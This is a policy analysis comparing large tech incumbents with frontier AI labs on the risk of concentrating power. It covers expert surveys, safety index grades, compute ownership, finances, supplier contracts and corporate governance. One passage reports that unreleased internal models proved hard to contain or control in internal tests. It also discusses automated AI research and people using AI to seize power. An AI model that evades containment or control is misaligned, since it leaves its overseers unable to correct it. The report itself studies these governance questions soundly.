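
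Other comments also pointed toward incumbents. One expert noted that the ten largest companies made up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies that then included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The expert granted that this might be a bubble. Another described trouble getting chips for an AI startup and said the main cloud providers favored existing corporate clients, many of whom were also shareholders. These comments explain how incumbents might use their position, but don't show how many of the experts agreed.

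The experts also rated how responsible different actors were for dealing with each risk. Across nearly all the risks, they gave the highest ratings, typically 4 or 5 out of 5, to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a combination of the duty to act, the ability to act and the extent to which an actor causes the harm. A company could therefore get a high rating because it was well placed to help, even if it did little to cause the harm.

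The categories also do not separate large tech companies from specialist AI labs. Google and OpenAI both develop general-purpose AI, so they fall into the same group. Companies that supply compute, cloud services or data form another group, which received comparatively low ratings for responsibility. Amazon's cloud business belongs to this second group, and Alphabet belongs to both. The low ratings do not show that the experts see little danger in owning data centers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they combined suppliers of data with suppliers of compute, whose responsibilities differ. They also found that disagreements about responsibility were largely about values, so more data would not resolve them.

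Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the remaining danger to economies of scale in compute, advantages that grow as a company uses its own models, and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. They argue that technical safeguards on models cannot solve these problems, which should be addressed through competition policy, labor protection and wider governance. If they are right, a company's grade for technical safety is a poor guide to whether it is concentrating power.

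### Grades for safety and openness

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

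| Company | Kind of company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Focused lab | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | Focused lab | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent (Alphabet) | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | Incumbent | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Focused lab | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Incumbent | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | Incumbent (SpaceX) | 0.65 | F | F |
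| DeepSeek | Focused lab | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Focused lab | 0.33 | F | F |

The two leading American labs did best, but the averages do not show that focused labs are more careful than incumbents. The five labs average 1.32 and the four incumbents 1.21, a tiny difference compared with the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. The order reverses if xAI counts as a lab because it began as one, with the incumbents averaging 1.40 and the labs 1.21. The index excludes Microsoft and Amazon because the institute selects companies mainly for having highly capable models of their own.

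Grades can also change quickly. Axios (2026) reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition, published the winter before, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Companies of both kinds have also retreated from earlier promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors do. The same four companies have reversed earlier bans on military use, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

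Most of the index concerns dangers other than power concentration. Its indicators include whether a model would help someone build a weapon, whether attackers can remove its safeguards, and whether its developer could keep it under control. Most of these threats come from outsiders or from the AI itself, and the company is supposed to protect against them. A company could do this very well and still grow too powerful to regulate. It might even grow faster, since governments and banks would prefer to buy from a developer with a good safety record. The Future of Life Institute lists concentration of power among the harms that its assessment of current harms does not capture well.

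Some of the findings are still relevant to restraint. Reviewers criticized OpenAI because its leaders can override its internal safety advisers. They also found it unclear whether any body within Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so the others may be no better.

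Whistleblowers are another possible restraint, and the labs look better on published policy. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Meta's policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing it. They also thought OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers fell short of its policy. An employee deciding whether to report a chief executive would probably care more about how the company had treated previous whistleblowers than about its written policy.

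The index depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators, so a secretive company with good practices would lose marks. The institute accepts that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. This is less of a flaw when judging power, because secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to act in time.

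SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, which explain how developers will identify and limit severe risks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas, although its own reviewers decided the grades. Similar ratings of a framework from the two organizations would therefore be weaker confirmation than two entirely separate assessments. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. Openness helps journalists and regulators notice abuses but does not give them the power to stop those abuses, and a company could publish every detail of a model while still owning the data centers its rivals need.

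A good grade might be weak evidence that a company's leaders would accept limits on their own power, if leaders who accept limits on one kind of danger are more likely to do so. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a gap between reassuring public statements and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Two of those companies are incumbents by the classification above and one is a lab, so reassuring statements alone are not enough reason to trust either kind of company.

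### What each ranking measures

The rankings seem to conflict mainly because they measure different things, so an incumbent can score highly for size and poorly for safety.

| Ranking or survey | What it measures | What it suggests about incumbents and labs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | One executive's view of which actors are likeliest to abuse AI for power | Both rank below states, in a single group | Probabilities, and any distinction between companies |
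| The Economist | Tycoons' wealth, control and company size | Founders of large incumbents rank above heads of labs | Future growth, access to the best models, and whether courts or governments could intervene |
| Brandt and Segal | Which non-state actors experts expect to gain most from AI | AI companies lead, but one answer covers both kinds | How much power they would gain, and which kind of company would gain it |
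| Saeri and colleagues | Experts' estimates of harm, and who should address it | Developers of both kinds share high responsibility | The likelihood that any particular company causes the harm |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices, governance and disclosure | Two labs lead, but the averages for the two kinds are close | Market power, Microsoft and Amazon |
| SaferAI's ratings | The quality of published safety frameworks | Allows comparison of individual companies' frameworks | Whether a company's leaders would misuse its AI |
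| Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much developers disclose about their models | Allows comparison of individual developers' openness | Whether outsiders could act on what they learn |

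## What each kind of company owns and what it must rent

None of those rankings measures the chips, money, customers and models that each company could use to gain power. The incumbents own far more than the labs, but the gap in what they use is much smaller because OpenAI and Anthropic rent huge amounts of compute, mostly from companies that compete with them.

### Six companies compared

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much of the world's AI compute each large company owns. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer uses, regardless of who owns it. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives the incumbents' planned capital spending, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The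 incumbents' revenue, profit and user numbers come from their annual results and earnings calls. CNBC reported OpenAI's revenue for 2025, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported Anthropic's latest quarter. The model rankings come from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers.

| Company | Layers owned | World AI compute, end of 2025 | Spending in 2026 | Revenue and profit | Users | Best released model, November 2026 |
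|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | All four | Owns about 25% | Up to $205 billion of capital spending | $403 billion and $132 billion in 2025 | Gemini app: over 750 million a month (early 2026) | Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third |
| Microsoft | All four, though it makes few chips and its models are weaker | Owns about 17% | About $170 billion of capital spending | $282 billion and $102 billion in the year to June 2025 | Copilot apps: over 150 million a month (late 2025) | Less advanced than Google's or Meta's |
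| Amazon | All four, though its models are weaker | Owns about 12% | About $220 billion of capital spending | $717 billion and $78 billion in 2025 | Rufus shopping assistant: 250 million during 2025 | Less advanced than Google's or Meta's |
| Meta | Models and products, plus data centers and some chips for its own use | Owns about 11% | Up to $145 billion of capital spending | $201 billion and $60 billion in 2025 | All its apps: about 3.6 billion a day (late 2025) | Muse Wonder, 44 points |
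| OpenAI | Models and products | Owns very little, uses about 9% | About $50 billion on compute, mostly rented | About $13 billion in 2025, with a loss | About 1 billion | GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked second |
| Anthropic | Models and products | Owns very little, uses about 6% | Nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating loss of $0.6 billion | No comparable count | Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first with 65 points |

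To compare different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's top speed at a standard kind of arithmetic by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, counts as about 2.3 H100s. On this measure, Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, almost 4 million of them in TPUs. Microsoft has just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million and Meta about 2.25 million. Google's 5 million is roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million, and the other shares in the table are calculated from that figure. Top speed is an imperfect guide to usefulness because, as Epoch points out, chips also differ in memory and in how stable their software is.

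Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone owned about 55%, well below the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs give for those three.

These share estimates are also becoming outdated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity has grown at the same rate, about 60% of the compute that exists at the end of 2026 will be newer than the estimates. Google could have gained or lost several percentage points of share in that time.

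### Owning compute and using it

The order changes when Epoch counts the chips companies use rather than the chips they own. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's main AI lab about 1 million. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so OpenAI may not have been ahead. But OpenAI was at least close to DeepMind, even though it owned almost no chips and DeepMind's parent owned more than any other company.

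DeepMind gets only about a third of Google's compute on these figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google also uses its chips for search and advertising and rents many of them to other companies. Alphabet's leaders could give DeepMind more. If they gave it everything, it would have almost three times as much as OpenAI, but Alphabet would have to break contracts with customers and damage its main business. Shifting a smaller share would be much easier. To get more compute, OpenAI would have to find a supplier with spare chips and pay for them.

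The leading labs are still far from controlling most of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The table's figure is lower, at 9%, probably partly because its total includes chips that were not yet running. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest includes chips used to select advertisements and run ordinary companies' software, so a fast-growing lab could still rent much more if owners were willing to displace other customers.

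If AI research could give one company a sudden lead, as Forethought fears, the share of compute a lab devotes to research is a better guide to the danger than its total compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. By Downing's estimate, less than a third of it went to serving customers and most went to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025.

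### Why the money and user figures are hard to compare

The spending column mixes purchases with rent. When Alphabet buys a chip, the full price counts as capital spending that year, even though the chip will run for several years. A lab that rents the same chip pays a smaller amount each year, which includes the owner's profit. Amazon's figure also covers warehouses and delivery. The large tech companies' planned spending therefore overstates how much more AI they can run this year than the labs can.

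Incumbents can risk a lot of money. Alphabet earned $132 billion in profit in 2025, about ten times OpenAI's revenue. But the AI building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). They are spending more cash than their businesses bring in, so even they could not wait out a bust forever.

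Anthropic is catching up quickly in revenue. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and about a sixth of Alphabet's average quarterly revenue in 2025. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, but only because its costs included a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss came from notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and an accounting rule counts that increase as a loss.

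The two labs' revenues are not directly comparable either. When a cloud company sells a lab's models, the lab can record the full price as revenue or only its own share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Anthropic records the full price and pays for the compute, whereas until 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20% of the price and did not pay for the compute. So if both labs had made the same sales through cloud companies, Anthropic would have reported more revenue.

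User numbers are even harder to compare. Meta's 3.6 billion are people who open Facebook, Instagram or another of its apps on a given day, and many of them never use its chatbot. Google's 750 million are people who use one app in a month, which leaves out those who only read AI answers in its search engine. Amazon's figure covers most of a year. OpenAI's one billion is closest to a count of people who chose to use an AI product. Someone who uses Claude through their employer's software might not appear in any count. For political influence, Meta's and Google's total reach matters most, because either company can put a new AI feature in front of billions of people without persuading them to install anything.

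### How far ahead the labs are

The labs still have the best released models, but they lead Alphabet by only weeks. Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into an Intelligence Index. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), it ranked Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 at half the cost per task. Three weeks earlier, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place while only selected users had access to it.

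Anthropic also leads on a second index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different scale. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it. Because the two indexes agree, the result is less likely to come from one company's choice of tests. But first place can change within a month, so it is a poor guide to who will lead next year.

The other incumbents are further behind. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, 21 points below Fable 5.2, although Meta also has a stronger version that this score does not cover. The 21-point gap does not convert reliably into months, because models improve in jumps. Carbon, for example, scored nine points above Google's previous model. Microsoft and Amazon develop large models too, but Epoch judged in early 2026 that their internal labs were much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

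Alphabet has both its own models and the other resources of an incumbent, which weakens the idea that labs have the models and incumbents have everything else. That idea is closer to the truth for Microsoft and Amazon, and it helps explain why they invested in labs.

### Unreleased models and automated research

Public rankings cannot show what developers have not released. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model in March and the other in October. The rankings would show a tie, even though the first company has had seven more months to build something better.

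Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, these models have been hard to contain or control. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report relies heavily on insiders, so we cannot determine from it exactly how large the gap between internal and public models is. Google DeepMind may also have comparable models, even though there is no similar report about it.

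In April 2026 Anthropic did not release its most capable model at the time, but offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) accepts that this may have been responsible but objects that one private company made the decision alone. Withholding a model can reduce the risk of misuse by outsiders, but it can also leave very few organizations with an unusual capability.

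An internal model matters most if it helps to build its successor. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days.

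These figures show that agents are doing real research, but they don't show how much the agents speed up OpenAI's progress. Researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage, and someone still has to find the failures. If the slowest step is waiting for a large experiment to finish, completing twice as many small tasks may save little time.

Google DeepMind looked at overall progress instead, and in October it reported no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

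Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, then gave a different impression. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Something may have changed in the weeks between, or the interview may have used a looser definition than the earlier measurements, one that would count ordinary coding help as self-improvement.

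We therefore cannot say which kind of company is further along in automating research, because OpenAI counted finished tasks while DeepMind tracked the rate of progress, and both have reasons to impress investors and reassure regulators. If DeepMind's October finding still holds, compute remains a major constraint, which favors Alphabet. If Kavukcuoglu's account is closer to the truth, a lead of a few weeks could become more valuable, and any of the three frontier developers might gain it.

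### How a cloud company comes to own part of a lab

In a typical deal, a cloud company invests in a lab and the lab promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cloud company invests $10 billion, gets $8 billion back in payments for cloud services, and spends $5 billion providing them. It has paid a net $7 billion for $10 billion worth of shares and gained a large customer, and the lab has obtained chips it could not otherwise afford. The example shows why both sides have found such deals attractive.

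The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received significant equity, certain revenue-sharing rights, and some consultation or control rights. Some terms were exclusive. The labs agreed to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' clouds, and some of the cloud companies could also see or use the labs' technology. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to change supplier and for their competitors to get compute, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that no other company could get.

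According to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that is critical of large tech companies, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2025 and had access to its intellectual property. Microsoft could also block OpenAI's conversion into an ordinary for-profit company. But under one clause, OpenAI's board could stop Microsoft from getting the lab's most advanced technology.

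Those terms changed in October 2025, when the companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake that later fundraising could dilute. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but it became freer to choose other suppliers because Microsoft gave up the first right to supply its compute.

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic through shares that carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no votes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported the stakes they would hold after Anthropic's public offering in November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported a 12% cap on Amazon's stake. It is unclear how this cap fits with the projected 14.7%, but the two figures may count the shares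 differently.

A partner can have influence over a lab without owning any votes. Cloud companies sell Anthropic's models through online marketplaces, where they bill the customers and pass on the money after taking a fee. These sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026, or nearly $15 billion in those nine months, going by the company's quarterly figures. In its filing Anthropic said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." A disagreement with one of them could therefore affect Anthropic's compute, sales and funding at once.

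### What Anthropic has promised to pay

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, and that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. Together they exceed $1 trillion. The stated commitments alone equal about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

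Anthropic's commitments are less reckless than they sound if its revenue keeps growing, because it will pay them over many years. It also has plenty of cash for now. Nolan put its liquidity at $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an available credit line. Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these amounts equal about a quarter of the commitments. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

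Anthropic is already paying for having too little long-term capacity. Rijo attributes its third-quarter loss to $5 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, for which it pays significantly more than under its multi-year deals. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so short-term deals probably made up about half. In all of 2023, that spending was $433 million. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, which has roughly tripled each year.

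Fixed bills limit what a lab's leaders can do. A lab that owes hundreds of billions of dollars cannot easily slow down for a year over safety concerns, because its payments would continue while sales stalled. This pressure comes from contracts, so it would remain even if every executive wanted to be careful. An incumbent that has overspent on data centers faces some of the same pressure, but it can use the buildings for its other businesses or rent them out.

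### Whether suppliers can restrain a lab

Stanger argues that the company that trains a frontier model also owns the infrastructure it runs on. That description fits Alphabet much better than the two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies' employees run most of the data centers that hold the labs' models, and could in principle switch off the machines. No outsider has that power over Google's own data centers. If restraint depends only on whether outsiders could refuse to run a company's models, renting makes the labs considerably safer.

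For this check to work, a supplier would have to notice a problem, have the right to act on it and be willing to do so. Some suppliers have strong rights. inter.capital, an investment site, describes a compute deal worth up to $45 billion that either side can end with 90 days' notice. This is apparently Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which also owns a rival AI developer and so might welcome a reason to end the deal. But 90 days is a long time if someone is using AI to seize power, and most of Anthropic's other contracts run for years.

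A bigger problem is that suppliers may not be willing to cut off a lab. Google would lose a great deal by cutting off Anthropic. Parameter, an investment news site, reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud over five years, and that Google has pledged to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. In a dispute, Google could lose the contract and its Anthropic shares could fall in value. Amazon is in a similar position. Suppliers might still act after an obvious crime, but they are unlikely to risk so much over a suspicion.

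The rights suppliers have negotiated mostly protect their money. Rijo reported that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. This gives Google leverage, but it rewards Anthropic for growing faster. The same is true of a fixed promise to buy more compute each year. I am not aware of any...

A supplier can weaken a lab's internal restraints, as Microsoft did in November 2023 when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

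The alternative reading is that labs extend their suppliers' reach.

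## Governance documents and who can overrule the leaders

If suppliers are unlikely to cut off a lab, the people best placed to restrain its leaders are those who can dismiss them. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures that few outsiders understand, but their charters and filings only partly support the view that their leaders are less accountable than those of an established company such as Meta. Directors normally appoint and dismiss a chief executive, and shareholders elect the directors. Anyone with most of the votes can therefore replace a board that defies them, and at some of the largest established tech companies one or two founders have those votes.

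### Founders and ordinary shareholders at the incumbents

Meta has dual-class shares, a structure that gives founders more votes than their share of ownership. Each ordinary share carries one vote, while the special shares, nearly all of which belong to Mark Zuckerberg, carry ten. In recent years he has owned about 13% of the company and held about 61% of the votes. In a company with 100 shares, for example, a founder with 13 special shares would have 130 votes against 87 for everyone else, or 60% of the total. Zuckerberg is also chief executive and chairman. Meta's board could legally dismiss him, but he could then vote the directors out.

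Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet through similar ten-vote shares. Sundar Pichai is chief executive, and Alphabet's board could dismiss him with the founders' support. Page and Brin could therefore have Pichai removed if he tried to gain too much power. If the two founders agreed, no other shareholder could outvote them, though they would still need executives to carry out their wishes.

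Microsoft gives every share one vote, and no shareholder is close to a majority. Its largest shareholders are asset managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which invest other people's savings. If the board dismissed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, he would not have the votes to reverse the decision. Amazon also has a single class of ordinary shares, and Jeff Bezos owns less than a tenth of them. This arrangement is the most accountable on paper, but asset managers want good returns, so they are more likely to act against an executive who loses money than against one who makes the company dangerously powerful at a profit.

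The law does not require the board of any of these four companies to pursue a public purpose. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out. All four must publish their finances, main risks, executive pay and largest shareholders. Securities law does not require them to reveal what an unreleased model can do or who in the company may use it, although state safety laws now require some disclosure from frontier developers, both large tech companies and specialist labs.

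Founder control is also becoming more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors have had little financial reason to resist. Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

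### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether, but according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it changed the plan after pressure from Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity." The attorneys general had this power because OpenAI started as a charity, and they have no equivalent role at Alphabet,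 Meta or Anthropic.

In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than that of most public benefit corporations, which balance shareholders' interests with their mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, benefits all of humanity.

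A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of its board meetings. OpenAI must report publicly each year on progress toward its mission. Because it has not sold shares to the public, it does not have to publish the regular accounts that investors in Alphabet or Anthropic receive. California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors.

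These terms formally make Sam Altman answerable to the Foundation, which he does not own, but the Foundation and the company share most of their directors. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that Altman selected the current board himself and that its members are hardly more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). California required just one director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duty to the mission, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

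The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That goes slightly too far, since the nonprofit's board did try to impose its judgment by dismissing Altman in 2023. The failure of that attempt is a better reason to doubt the nonprofit's control.

The conditions are also better suited to preventing unsafe products than excessive power. Someone planning to seize power might never release the model they meant to use. Kolter's committee oversees development as well as release, so it could probably intervene in internal deployment (a developer's own use of an unreleased model). It is less clear that "safety and security" would cover a steady growth in OpenAI's political or economic influence. The conditions could also change. If OpenAI's structure puts off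 investors when it tries to go public, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the conditions.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. Law professor Stavros Gadinis told ABC News that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run the company, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to refuse such an offer. But the status does more to permit restraint than to compel it, because directors have wide discretion over what counts as a benefit, and under Delaware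 law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they strike the balance.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust matters more because it chooses directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust now elects four of seven, although one of those seats needs additional approval. Existing trustees appoint new ones to one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely.

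The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be a reasonable choice for restraining power, since noticing that a chief executive is avoiding oversight takes experience of institutions and a willingness to confront people, as well as some technical knowledge.

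The founders elect the other three directors with their 50.1% of the general vote, which comes from a single special share with no claim on profits. Lichtenberg puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares, and his figures imply that the seven of them own about 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Doing so now would leave them with about 2% of the company, but the special share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. Zuckerberg's votes, by contrast, come from his ordinary holdings, so he would have to keep those shares to keep the votes.

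The special share has limits that Zuckerberg's shares lack. It belongs to a company that all seven founders own together. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, are two of the seven, so they would need at least two more founders to form a majority. The share also disappears if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days.

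In an ordinary dispute, the Trust's four directors could probably dismiss Amodei even if every founder objected, but it is less clear whether they could make the decision last. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out a rule that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its filing, Fried, who was mainly concerned with protecting investors, called this rule a useful "kill switch" because it would discourage trustees from going too far. For anyone worried about the founders, the rule's value depends on who controls enough votes to use it.

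Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can now overrule the Trust with the employees' support. Employees will hold a separate class of share that votes only on limited matters. If Anthropic counts such a vote in the usual way, outside shareholders cannot overrule the Trust without the founders, because outside shareholders have only 49.9% of the votes. If the vote requires a supermajority, the founders cannot overrule the Trust alone. The Trust is therefore a real check as long as a substantial number of employees would side with it against the founders who hired them.

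Anthropic's suppliers would not decide that contest. Neither the stakes of Amazon and Google nor the shares that Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies bought privately when Anthropic went public carry a general vote. Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so it may opt out of some requirements for independent directors. Meta has the same option, while OpenAI promised California that most of its company's directors would be independent.

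### Zuckerberg's control compared with Altman's and Amodei's

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who controls the general shareholder vote | Public purpose that binds the board | Main disclosure duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | Page and Brin, with just over half | None | Public-company filings |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg, with about 61% | None | Public-company filings |
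| Microsoft | The board | Nobody | None | Public-company filings |
| Amazon | The board | Nobody | None | Public-company filings |
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The Foundation chooses the directors | Its mission, which alone counts on safety and security | Annual public report, plus notices to California |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the Trust elects | The founders, with 50.1%, but this elects only three of seven directors | Long-term benefit of humanity, balanced against other interests | Public-company filings |

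Zuckerberg has more formal control over Meta than Altman has over OpenAI or Amodei has over Anthropic, which counts against the view that labs are less accountable. Zuckerberg can elect Meta's entire board on his own. Altman does not have the votes to choose his board, and Amodei shares his votes with six other people and cannot use them to elect a majority of directors. Microsoft's chief executive is easier to dismiss than any of them, so the important distinction is whether a founder controls the company, which is true of some incumbents and not others.

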